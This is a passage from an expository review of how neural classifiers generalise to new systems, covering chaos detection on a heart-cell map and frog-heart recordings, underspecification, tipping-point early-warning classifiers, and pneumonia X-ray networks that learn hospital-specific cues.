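An electrical pulse makes the voltage across a heart cell's membrane jump, and the voltage then returns to rest. The time this takes is the action potential duration, A. If pulses arrive every T milliseconds, the cell rests for a time D before it responds again. After a short rest, the next action potential is shorter too:

A(next) = 258 + 125 · e^(−0.068(D − 43.54)) − 350 · e^(−0.028(D − 43.54))

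D = n · T − A

All times are in milliseconds. A cell that has rested for less than 43.54 ms does not respond, so n is the smallest whole number that makes D at least that long. With n = 2, the cell responds to every second pulse. The shortest rest that allows a response gives an action potential of 33 ms, and a very long rest gives nearly 258 ms.

The team ran this map at 12,000 values of T between 55 and 400 ms and labelled each series by its Lyapunov exponent. They min-max normalised the series and repeated the test with random noise of 0.5 and 1 ms added to every duration. A network qualified if all its accuracies were above 75% and the noise changed fewer than 1% of its labels. One network met all the conditions.

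| | Required | Chosen network, no noise | Chosen network, 1 ms noise | Always "regular" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series | above 75% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 80.3% |
| Regular series | above 75% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Constant series | above 75% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Periodic series | above 75% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Chaotic series | above 75% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 0% |
| Labels changed by noise | below 1% | | 0.5% | 0% |

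A program that always answered "regular" would meet every condition except the one on chaotic series. When the noise was strongest, the chosen network exceeded the 75% threshold for that condition by about half a percentage point. No network would have met a threshold of 76%, and the team does not explain why it chose 75%.

### Where the chosen network fails

The network misclassified about 590 of the 12,000 noise-free series, and about 560 of those were chaotic series that it classified as regular. Most lie at the edges of the chaotic ranges of T. Mayora-Cebollero and colleagues show two examples, at T = 83.75 and T = 111.695, and point out that the high values in both series vary very little.

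The equation shows why. At T = 83.75, part of the orbit runs 218, 214, 219, 213, 220, 212, 221, 210, 222, 209, 224, 206 before dropping to 35. During this stretch the cell responds to every fourth pulse, or once every 335 ms. An action potential of 216 ms would leave a rest of 119 ms, which produces another action potential of 216 ms. The map's slope at that point is −1.14, so any deviation from 216 changes sign at each beat and grows by only 14%. The deviation takes about 18 beats to grow tenfold, and until then the series looks like a cycle of two. The other example behaves the same way because three pulses at T = 111.695 also take 335 ms.

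The logistic map also has a constant solution, with slope 2 − μ. Chaos begins near μ = 3.57, so in the chaotic range the slope's magnitude is at least 1.57 and a deviation grows tenfold within about five steps. Chaotic logistic orbits therefore cannot alternate around this value for long. The map does produce long, nearly regular stretches just below μ = 3.828, where an orbit almost repeats every three steps, but this range is narrow and supplies few training series. The design also has trouble with weak chaos on the logistic map itself. Barrio and colleagues show a chaotic but nearly periodic series at μ = 3.857 that their recurrent network classified as regular.

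### The recordings and their labels

To record the heart signals, the team removed each heart from the frog, kept it alive in a salt solution, and pushed a fine electrode into single cells while pacing the tissue at different rates. Each recording is a list of action potential durations at one pacing rate. Of the 52 recordings from the first heart, 42 have 100 values or fewer and the shortest has 15, while the training series had 1,000.

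No exponent can be computed for these recordings, so the researchers labelled them by hand. A recording counts as regular if its irregular beginning takes up less than a quarter of its length and some regularity follows. If the irregular part is longer, or if regular stretches appear within general irregularity, it counts as chaotic. A steady heartbeat still varies slightly, so a recording also counts as regular if its values differ by less than about 25 ms after the beginning, or if they steadily rise or fall.

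| | First heart | Second heart |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 52 | 24 |
| Network correct | 47 (90%) | 22 (92%) |
| Always "regular" correct | 39 (75%) | 20 (83%) |
| Chaotic recordings correct | 12 of 13 | 3 of 4 |
| Regular recordings correct | 35 of 39 | 19 of 20 |

Five of the network's seven errors on the hearts were regular recordings that it classified as chaotic, the opposite of its errors on the heart-cell equation. Three of these recordings, all from the first heart, begin irregularly and then settle to a steady value. The logistic training data contained no such series because the team discarded the first 11,000 steps of every run. The tests on the heart-cell equation did not check for this weakness either, because the team discarded the early beats.

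Mayora-Cebollero and colleagues put "incorrect" in quotation marks when discussing the first heart's five errors, arguing that these recordings mix regular and chaotic patterns and are too short for anyone to classify accurately. That is probably true, but the same doubt applies to some recordings where the network and the rules agree. The network's scores can help identify some doubtful cases. Its probability for the chosen label was below two thirds for two of the 52 recordings, one of which was an error. The team suggests sending such cases to an expert.

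Standard chaos tests did worse on the first heart. Permutation entropy, which measures how evenly a series uses the possible orderings of a few successive values, was above 0.5 for almost every recording and did not clearly separate the two classes. The 0–1 test for chaos should give a value near 0 or 1, but it gave an intermediate value for about 20 of the 52 recordings. Both methods need longer series. The team did not try a simple rule based on the range of the values in milliseconds, which would have been a stronger competitor because the hand labels rely partly on that range.

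### Underspecification

Nine of the ten networks failed at least one condition on the heart-cell equation, although all ten had passed on the logistic map. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on new data from the source system. Such a procedure has no basis for choosing a network that also works on other systems.

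They illustrate this with an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people initially grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D = 10, or 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. Similarly, the networks in the section on curves agreed inside the training interval but separated outside it.

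Underspecification differs from the failure on quasi-periodic orbits, where training led every network to rely on the repetition cue and all of them failed about equally. Choosing among networks trained from different random starts can help only if they perform differently on the target, so it does not help when the training data favour a spurious cue.

D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in much larger systems. They trained 50 image networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its rank on pixelated ones. They also trained 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic data on British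 people. The rank correlation between accuracy on other British people and accuracy on people of other backgrounds was only 0.135.

Later work has found larger gaps. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports language models that almost all score above 99% on a standard check but between 10% and 70% on sentences that test generalisation. Ten seeds of a single method ranged from 54% to 73%. However, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a strong linear relation between source and target accuracy across common benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because benchmarks compare models whose source scores differ widely, and a much better model usually does better elsewhere too. When ten networks' source scores differ by only a fraction of a point, those scores can predict hardly anything about target accuracy. *Accuracy on the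 wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant input features, can make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, identified the different rules that such networks learn. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested, as in (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings such as )(, which have equal numbers in the wrong order, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few judged the string by its first symbol. For networks with two or three layers,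 the rule depended on the training settings and the random seed.

### Choosing a network by a stand-in

The heart-cell equation resembles the heart and its labels can be computed, so the team could use it as a stand-in to choose a network without labelled recordings. Boullé and colleagues, by contrast, chose the Lorenz variable z after seeing scores on the target system.

A stand-in works if the network that does best on it also does well on the target. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) found that choosing image classifiers by accuracy on artificially altered images gave clearly better results on new kinds of images than choosing by accuracy on the training kind. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) used a combination of features left out of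 the training data as the stand-in, and choosing by it usually worked less well than choosing by source accuracy, which itself fell about nine points short of the best possible choice. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared seeds by how often a network's answers provably withstand small changes to the image. Seeds that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on another (correlation at least 0.97), but for images of frost on Mars the correlation was as low as 0.31.

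Like the recordings, the heart-cell equation produces steady beats, alternating beats and skipped pulses. The noise test was also well chosen, because normalisation magnifies the small variations of a steady heartbeat, so a useful network has to classify rescaled noise as regular. But the simulated series have 1,000 values and lack the recordings' irregular beginning. The equation also describes a single cell whose next action potential depends only on the last rest, while the team notes that real heart tissue also depends on its earlier pacing history. Shortening the simulated series to between 15 and 205 values and keeping the early beats would have matched the recordings more closely with almost no extra work.

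The selection may also find no network that meets the conditions. If one start in ten meets them, a fresh set of ten contains none about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The team reports one set, so to measure how well the method works, they would have to repeat it with new sets and compare the chosen networks on the hearts. In medical imaging, variation between seeds similarly raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another (*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, 2025).

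A different approach is to look inside the networks. Li and colleagues examined a transformer's attention patterns, which show the symbols it draws on, on strings like those it was trained on. They used these patterns to predict which rule it would follow on new strings. Corbetta and de Jong's period matrix is a similar idea, but they did not test it on a second map. Nobody has used either method to choose a chaos classifier for a new system.

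### How much two hearts can show

The second heart is the cleaner test because the team had apparently settled on the network before adding that heart. The version of the study in Mayora Cebollero's thesis uses the same network and thresholds but includes only the first heart. The labelling rules did change, however. The thesis did not count a recording as regular just because it steadily rises or falls. The labels for the first heart are the same under both versions, but the team does not say how many labels for the second heart depend on the change.

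Only four of the 24 recordings from the second heart were chaotic, and the network got two more right than a constant guess would have. Across both hearts, it recognised 15 of 17 chaotic recordings. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 97%, even if the recordings were independent. Recordings from the same heart probably resemble each other, which makes the uncertainty larger. The study is good evidence that a network trained only on the logistic map can classify recordings from these two hearts, but weak evidence about how it would do on a third.

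### Whether the result proves universality

Mayora-Cebollero and colleagues call their result "a de facto proof" that most dynamical phenomena are general and universal. They trained on the logistic map partly because many other systems share some of its properties. The best known is the period-doubling ratio of about 4.669, which is the same for all maps whose graph has a smooth hump like the logistic map's.

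The heart-cell equation does not have that shape. While n stays the same, the longer an action potential is, the shorter the next one. When the rest becomes too short, n goes up by one and the duration of the next action potential jumps up. A curve that only falls allows no cycle longer than two, so the chaos in this map depends on the jumps. This strengthens the team's result, because the chosen network handled a map outside the class that the ratio covers. The Hénon map, on which the Zaragoza group tested its picture networks, is much more like the logistic map.

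The need to select a network counts against the claim. If the logistic map contained everything a network needs to recognise chaos in any system, all ten networks should have passed on the heart-cell equation, but only one did, and it only just passed on chaotic series. Several rules fit the logistic data. At least one of them also works on the heart-cell equation, but the team needed that equation to find it. Saltas and Lukes-Gerakopoulos claim universal features only for Hamiltonian systems, and even there their ten networks did not transfer equally well. A direct test of universality would use maps of several different types, as *Detecting chaos in lineage-trees* (2021) did with a network that reads branching data.

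The team could also have run the nine rejected networks on the 76 recordings, which would take seconds. If they did as well as the chosen one, the selection was unnecessary and the case for universality would be stronger. If they did clearly worse, the heart-cell equation was a good stand-in for real hearts, and the random starting weights determined whether a network trained on the logistic map could classify a heart.

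## Tipping-point classifiers trained on a library of simulated systems

The networks in the frog-heart study were all trained on a single equation. Other researchers train a network on thousands of different equations, but for a narrower task. The network detects whether a system is approaching a tipping point, which is an abrupt and often irreversible change in its behaviour. There is a mathematical reason to expect such a network to work on new systems: very different systems come to resemble one another shortly before certain kinds of tipping point.

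### Why systems near a bifurcation behave alike

A bifurcation is a change in the kind of behaviour a system settles into, which happens when a parameter crosses a threshold. The logistic map has one at μ = 3, where it stops settling to a constant value and starts alternating between two values. As μ approaches 3 from below, the map recovers from disturbances more and more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down. Its slope at the constant value is 2 − μ, so half of a small deviation remains after one step at μ = 2.5, and 90% remains at μ = 2.9.

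A one-line model shows how it appears in noisy measurements:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

Here x is the deviation from equilibrium, a is the fraction of it that remains after one step, and the noise is an independent random push at each step. Each step multiplies V, the variance of x, by a² and adds s², the variance of the noise. V stops changing when V = a²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − a²).

| a | Steps until a deviation halves | Variance of x, in units of the noise variance | Correlation between successive values |
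|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

At a = 1, nothing pulls the system back any more. The last two columns show the classical warning signs, the variance and the correlation between successive values (the lag-1 autocorrelation). Researchers compute both in a window that slides along the record and look for a trend. Before a period doubling, such as the one at μ = 3, a is negative, so the variance rises as in the table but the autocorrelation falls towards −1.

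Large systems behave this simply too. Suppose each step leaves 99% of a deviation in one variable and 50% of a deviation in another. After ten steps, about 90% of the first deviation remains and 0.1% of the second, so only the first variable still matters. The centre manifold theorem generalises this to systems with very many variables, which follow the motion of one or two slow variables close to a bifurcation. That motion is equivalent to one of a short list of equations, called normal forms.

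Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, built a classifier on this theorem. The classifier covers three bifurcations of continuous-time systems, with the threshold at μ = 0.

| Bifurcation | Normal form | What happens at the threshold | Recovery rate at distance d from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | dx/dt = μ − x² | the resting state vanishes and the system jumps elsewhere | 2√d |
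| Transcritical | dx/dt = μx − x² | two resting states exchange stability, usually smoothly | d |
| Hopf | two equations | a resting state gives way to an oscillation | d |

If the distance to the tipping point shrinks to a quarter of its value, the recovery rate halves before a fold but falls to a quarter before the other two types. Such differences could in principle reveal which type is coming. The nonlinear terms x² and x³ could also help, because noise pushes a slowly recovering system further from equilibrium, where these terms are no longer negligible. Variance and autocorrelation mostly reflect the slowing, which all three types share.

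### A library of random equations

Bury and colleagues built their library from random pairs of equations in two variables. Each equation had ten possible terms, up to third powers, with random coefficients, half of them set to zero. They kept the systems that settled to an equilibrium and used a program to find bifurcations as each remaining coefficient varied. They then simulated each case twice with added noise, once with the coefficient moving steadily to its threshold and once with it fixed. The network was trained to classify the part of each series before the transition as fold, Hopf, transcritical or neutral, the label for runs with a fixed coefficient. One training set had 500,000 series of 500 values, and the other had 200,000 series of 1,500.

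The team also varied the sampling rate from one to ten points per unit of time, so the library contains slow and fast versions of similar behaviour, unlike the Lorenz x series. Finally, they subtracted a smoothed copy of each series and divided the residual by its average absolute value.

On held-out series from the library, the F1 score was 84.2% for the shorter series and 88.2% for the longer ones. The transfer test used six other systems. Three were simulated: a harvested population, a predator with its prey, and a disease whose spread depends on opinions about vaccination. Three were measured: Mediterranean sediments that record losses of oxygen, a heated tube that starts to hum, and ancient shifts of climate. The test used AUC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking of the series and 1 for a perfect one. The network clearly beat both variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons.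 In the other two, all three methods were close to chance on the number of infected people, and the network only matched autocorrelation on the ancient climate data. The network also usually identified the right type of bifurcation, though for the heated tube it scored the correct type, Hopf, only slightly higher than a fold.

The choice of measured systems favored the classifier, because Bury and colleagues picked ones in which earlier studies had already reported critical slowing down. For the sediments and the climate shifts, the team also simulated the series without a transition, using the model in the last section fitted to the first fifth of each record. The results therefore don't show how often the network would raise an alarm on a real record without a transition.

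### A library of normal forms

Heartbeats and insect generations come in steps, and systems that advance in steps have bifurcations of their own, period doubling among them. Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, trained a classifier for five of these types. They skipped the random search and started from the normal forms. For period doubling, the training equation was

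x(t+1) = −(1 + μ) · x(t) ± x(t)³ + random terms of degree 4 to 10 + noise

with μ rising steadily to 0, where the slope reaches −1. They made 10,000 such models for each type and trained on 60,000 series in six equal classes, one of them without a bifurcation.

A classifier trained on stretches from the middle of the series had an F1 score of 0.66 on held-out series, while one trained on stretches that ran right up to the bifurcation scored 0.85. When they only had to predict whether any bifurcation was coming, they scored 0.79 and 0.97. Much of the confusion was between the transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations, whose normal forms share the term (1 + μ)·x and differ only in whether the other term is x² or x³. The classifier trained on the final stretches still separated them better than chance, so it probably uses the x² and x³ terms to some extent.

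The team averaged the two classifiers and tested them on five published models, each with a different bifurcation.

| Model | Bifurcation | Share of 25 test conditions in which the network had the highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Paced heart cell with memory | period doubling | 84% |
| Business cycles | Neimark–Sacker (onset of oscillation) | 100% |
| Harvested population | fold | 100% |
| Predator and prey | transcritical | 80% |
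| Simplified Lorenz system in steps | pitchfork | 100% |

The network beat variance and autocorrelation on every model when results were pooled across all 25 combinations of five noise levels and five speeds of approach.

The last test used clumps of beating heart cells from chick embryos. After the researchers added a drug that blocks potassium channels, the interval between beats in some clumps began to alternate between long and short, which is a period doubling. The test included 23 such recordings and 23 segments of recordings without a transition, so the negative cases here were real data. The network correctly classified 16 of the 23 period doublings (70%), compared with the 20% expected from choosing randomly among the five types. With so few recordings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 84%. The network classified some of the others as Neimark–Sacker bifurcations,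 apparently because the autocorrelation rose at first instead of falling. At the simpler task of predicting whether any transition was coming, it was only slightly better than variance.

The labels in this experiment are more reliable than those for the frog hearts. Bury and colleagues plotted each interval against the next and placed the onset where the slope fell below −0.95, close to the theoretical −1, and stayed there for ten beats. They also knew in advance that a map describes these cells well. The 2023 classifier was trained only on bifurcations of maps, so its user must first decide whether a system changes in discrete steps.

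### A single source system chosen for its physics

In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on only one system, the Ising model, which is a grid of magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When the temperature or an outside magnetic field passes a critical value, the grid as a whole changes state. Theory predicts that before such a phase transition, the grid's fluctuations slow down and distant parts of it begin to fluctuate together. The network received statistics that measure these effects, such as variance, autocorrelation and spatial correlation, instead of the grid itself.

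On new Ising data, accuracy was 96% for abrupt transitions and over 99% for continuous ones. The team then applied the networks to a model of vegetation that collapses when rainfall drops too low, where the best AUC was 0.94, and to a model of brine channels connecting through sea ice, where it was 0.97. On the Mediterranean sediments, the networks did passably, but worse than the 2021 classifier.

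Results on large climate simulations were mixed, with the AUC ranging from 0.90 to below 0.5 across four climate models. Dylewsky and colleagues selected the transitions by how abrupt they were, without knowing what caused them. A rare extreme event can produce a sudden shift in such a simulation with no loss of stability beforehand, in which case the data contain no warning.

### Variety in the library and the part played by theory

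Training on a library of systems makes a classifier less likely to rely on spurious cues such as repetition on the logistic map. Each system has its own equation, speed and noise level, so a cue found in only one system lowers the loss on only a few series, and training favours properties that most of the systems share. Variety also improves coverage, as the Lorenz variable z did within a single system.

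Training on a library of simulated systems does not remove cues that the simulation procedure puts into every series. *Optimal sampling of spatial patterns improves deep learning-based early warning signals* gives an example from networks that tell sudden from smooth transitions in simulated spatial patterns. The change in density from one snapshot to the next almost separated the two classes, because the snapshots were equally spaced in time while the driving parameter rose linearly. Real drivers need not rise linearly, so the cue is spurious, and any further systems simulated on the same schedule would also have contained it.

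Smoothing poses a similar risk. Bury and colleagues smoothed the 2021 library with one filter and their sediment and climate records with another, and a network may respond to traces a filter leaves in the data. Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026) reuse the 2021 library in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection* and smooth real records with the same filter as the training data.

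Variety also doesn't explain why a system outside the library should resemble one inside it. The seven-class recurrence-plot network was trained on four systems, and no theorem connects those four to the next one. For bifurcations, the centre manifold theorem provides that connection, because any system close enough to a fold behaves like the fold's normal form, whatever else it contains. The 2023 library had only five families of equations and the Ising network had a single source, yet both classifiers transferred. A few well-chosen systems can evidently replace many when theory identifies the features they share with the target.

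Theory also sets out when to expect transfer. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review published in October, list four conditions for warnings based on slowing down:

- a stable equilibrium loses its stability as a parameter passes slowly through a bifurcation;
- the noise is weak and of a simple kind;
- the data are good, plentiful and frequent enough to estimate the recovery rate;
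- the system is near enough to the threshold for the normal form to apply, and the parameter moves slowly in a consistent direction.

They add that researchers often cannot tell whether a given system meets these conditions. A classifier trained only on series that meet them has had no examples of what happens when a system does not.

### False alarms outside the library

Du Plessis and colleagues report that the classifiers remain prone to false alarms on data unlike their training sets. Some give a probability of 1 well before the transition, which is hard to interpret because the parameter might still stop or turn back. In the 2021 library, the parameter either moves all the way to the threshold or stays where it is. A high probability therefore means at most that a series resembles those in which the parameter reached the threshold.

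One response is to predict where the threshold lies. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, gave a network both the measured series and the driving parameter, and trained it to predict the parameter value at which the system would tip. On simulated systems outside its training set, the average error was about 9%. A user can compare the predicted value with the parameter's expected path, but only if the parameter has been measured.

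Grohganz and colleagues narrowed the classification to fold or no fold, because folds bring the abrupt changes that are hardest to reverse. This leaves transcritical bifurcations outside the training data, and classifiers regularly mistake them for folds, so the team added a separate check meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. They applied the method to sediment records reaching back more than 50 million years.

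In the journal's public review of *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, the referee Laiming Zhang raised objections that apply to most of this work. For two past climate events, the versions of the classifier for series of 500 and 1,500 values gave opposite answers. The analysis covered only intervals that lead up to known events. The classifier labeled all seven oxygen losses in the Mediterranean record as folds, but this would mean little if it also labeled the ordinary stretches between them as folds. Zhang also asked whether series from the same random system had ended up in both the training and the test data, in which case the F1 scores would overstate performance on new systems. The other referee, Chris Boulton, interpreted the results as showing that noisy series pass the added check whether or not they resemble the training data.

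### Coloured noise and fast change

The 2021 and 2023 libraries both used white noise, in which each random push is independent of the last. In coloured noise, successive pushes resemble each other, as a warm day tends to follow a warm day. If a system recovers completely in one step (a = 0) but is driven by noise whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9, its measured autocorrelation is 0.9, the same as for a system with a = 0.9 and white noise. If the noise then becomes more persistent over the years, the autocorrelation climbs even though the system's stability has not changed. In a library with only white noise, a climbing autocorrelation nearly always means a weakening system, so training does not teach the network to tell the two causes apart. Zhuge and colleagues included three climate models with coloured noise in their tests, and their network still had smaller errors than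 the older methods. Their network also received the driving parameter, which the 2021 classifier does not.

The speed of the parameter change matters because slow recovery takes time to show up in the data. Suppose a rises steadily from 0.9 to 1. Over 500 steps, the variance grows to about 63 times the noise variance by the time a reaches 1. Over 50 steps, it grows to only about 20 times, and the record has a tenth as many values from which to estimate it. In the tests on the five models, the 2023 classifier did worse when the parameter moved faster, as did variance and autocorrelation.

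### Tipping caused by rate or noise

Some systems tip without any bifurcation. If you move a bowl slowly, a ball inside it stays near the bottom, but if you jerk the bowl, the ball rolls over the rim. The bowl's shape never changes. A small equation has the same property:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

At any fixed λ, x has a stable equilibrium at −λ − 1 and recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2. When λ increases at speed r, the equilibrium moves, and y = x + λ obeys dy/dt = y² − 1 + r. With r = 0.5, y settles at −0.71, so x follows the equilibrium with a constant lag. With r = 1.5, the right-hand side is always positive, so y grows without limit and the system escapes. This escape is called rate-induced tipping, and it happens even though the equilibrium is equally stable at every fixed λ.

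In noise-induced tipping, random pushes carry a system out of a stable state that may not have weakened beforehand, so at best one can estimate the probability of the event. Flickering, in which noise moves a system back and forth between two stable states as it nears a bifurcation, is more predictable. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a network to detect flickering using 4,000 series from random polynomial equations. They tested it on six other equations, where the comparison series had a period of stronger noise instead of flickering. Variance rises in both cases, so it distinguished them only about as well as chance (AUC about 0.5). The network did much better than variance on all six equations.

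The team also tested the network on five measured records. It detected flickering in two records of dormouse body temperature before hibernation and one record of drying in Ethiopia. It missed the flickering in two other dormouse records, and the team suspects that the training set lacked temperature spikes spaced like those in these two records.

### Giving the network examples from the target

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, take another approach to predicting new kinds of tipping. Their network, TipPFN, uses in-context learning, which means it receives a few worked examples together with the question and its weights don't change. It learned from about 3.7 million simulated tasks, each with a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation in a randomly wired system of up to 16 variables. It estimates how far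 the driving parameter is from its threshold, using the series in question and between zero and three complete episodes from the same system.

The training library contains no rate-induced tipping. The table gives AUCs on simulated systems. The first row averages five models with bifurcations, and each other row covers a single model with rate-induced tipping.

| Test | Variance trend | 2021 classifier | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
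|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifurcations (five models) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Rate: Atlantic Ocean circulation | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Rate: saddle-node model | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Rate: Bautin model | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Rate: self-heating peat soil | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The 2021 classifier was worse than guessing on three of the four rate-induced cases. An AUC of 0.10 means that in about 90% of pairs, it ranked the series that tipped as safer than the one that didn't. Reversing its rankings would give 0.90, but knowing to reverse them requires labelled cases from the same system. Two such cases raised TipPFN's score on the ocean model from 0.26 to 0.91, and they may have done so by showing it which way to rank the series.

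The comparison puts the older classifier at some disadvantage, because it is built for at least 500 values and received stretched versions of windows of at most 128. When each method was given the length that suits it, TipPFN still led on six of eight systems with bifurcations. Some of the series without a transition also approached the threshold and then stopped or turned back, and the 2021 library contained no series like these.

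TipPFN also had an advantage in the simulated tests because it could observe extra variables that respond to the driving parameter, while the older methods received a single series. Sevinchan and colleagues list this as a limitation. The difference matters most for rate-induced tipping, because Du Plessis and colleagues point out that warnings for rapidly driven systems depend on knowing how the driver will change. The review also credits in-context learning with reasonable skill on noise-induced tipping, but the main results include no simulated system that tips through noise alone.

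When the team retrained the 2021 design on their own simulations, it still scored lower than TipPFN, so the larger library alone does not explain the gain. Having TipPFN predict a yes-or-no label instead of the distance to the threshold also lowered its scores. Network size mattered much less. A version with 140,000 weights reached an average AUC of 0.86 on simulated systems, compared with 0.89 for the full network with 210 million.

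The improvement mostly disappears on measured data. With two examples, the AUC was 0.51 for the onset of epileptic seizures and 0.52 for a noisy laboratory system with a Hopf bifurcation. It was well above chance only for populations of water fleas heading for extinction, at 0.83. A climate system that has never tipped has no earlier episodes to use as examples, so its examples would have to come from simulations. Simulated episodes worked at least as well as observed ones for the water fleas, but the simulations came from a model matched to that experiment.

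## Chest X-ray classifiers moved between hospitals

Researchers who train networks on chest X-rays depend on the images that hospitals have collected, whereas those who study tipping points can simulate as many systems as they like. Hospitals differ in how their images look and in how many of their patients are ill, so a network that can tell two hospitals apart can use the hospital as a cue for disease. The cue works on new images from the same hospitals, as repetition does on the logistic map, but is useless or misleading elsewhere.

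### Pneumonia classifiers at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise pneumonia and tested them at three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120 images, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396 and Indiana University's network 3,807. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

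A classifier that always answered "healthy" would be 99% accurate at the NIH, so the team reported AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the ill patient gets the higher score, with ties counting as half.

| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
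| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH network's score fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085 at the NIH. Both also scored lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, too wide to confirm drops of this size.

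Oddly, every network scored higher on the pooled images (last column) than on the images of either hospital alone. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but on each hospital's own images it did no better than the network trained only on that hospital.

### A classifier that reads only the hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each, of whom 300 are ill at A and 10 at B. A classifier detects which hospital an X-ray came from, uses no information from the lungs, and gives every patient that hospital's disease rate as a score, 0.30 at A and 0.01 at B. Hospital A has 96.8% of the 310 ill patients and 41.4% of the 1,690 healthy patients.

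| Ill patient at | Healthy patient at | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.968 × 0.586 = 0.567 | right |
| A | A | 0.968 × 0.414 = 0.401 | tie |
| B | B | 0.032 × 0.586 = 0.019 | tie |
| B | A | 0.032 × 0.414 = 0.013 | wrong |

The AUC is 0.567 plus half of 0.420, or about 0.78. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

Zech and colleagues found that a classifier ranking patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on their pooled test set, practically the same as the network trained at Mount Sinai. In nearly three quarters of that set's pairs of ill and healthy patients, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. The jointly trained network reached only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals, so to reach 0.931 overall it must have ranked the Mount Sinai patient higher in almost all of these pairs.

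On the pooled images, it is statistically sound for the network to use the hospital as evidence of illness. The odds of illness are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 at hospital A and 0.01/0.99 = 0.010 at hospital B, so before the lungs are considered, an image from A should get odds 42 times higher than one from B. If a third hospital, C, has images that look like A's but only 1% of its patients are ill, the network's odds are 42 times too high for everyone there. If C has one X-ray machine that resembles A's and another that resembles B's, the network also ranks patients less accurately, because healthy patients imaged on the first machine can score higher than ill patients imaged on the second.

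Part of the difference in disease rates came from the labels. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a patient as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's images also came from portable machines, which are used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

### How a network recognises a hospital

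Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One strong clue was the style of the metal token, which differs between hospitals, that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side.

The classifier could still have identified the hospital with the token covered. The team divided each image into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated that the image came from the NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 each gave a probability of at least 95%. The team suggests that image processing or compression leaves traces throughout the image.

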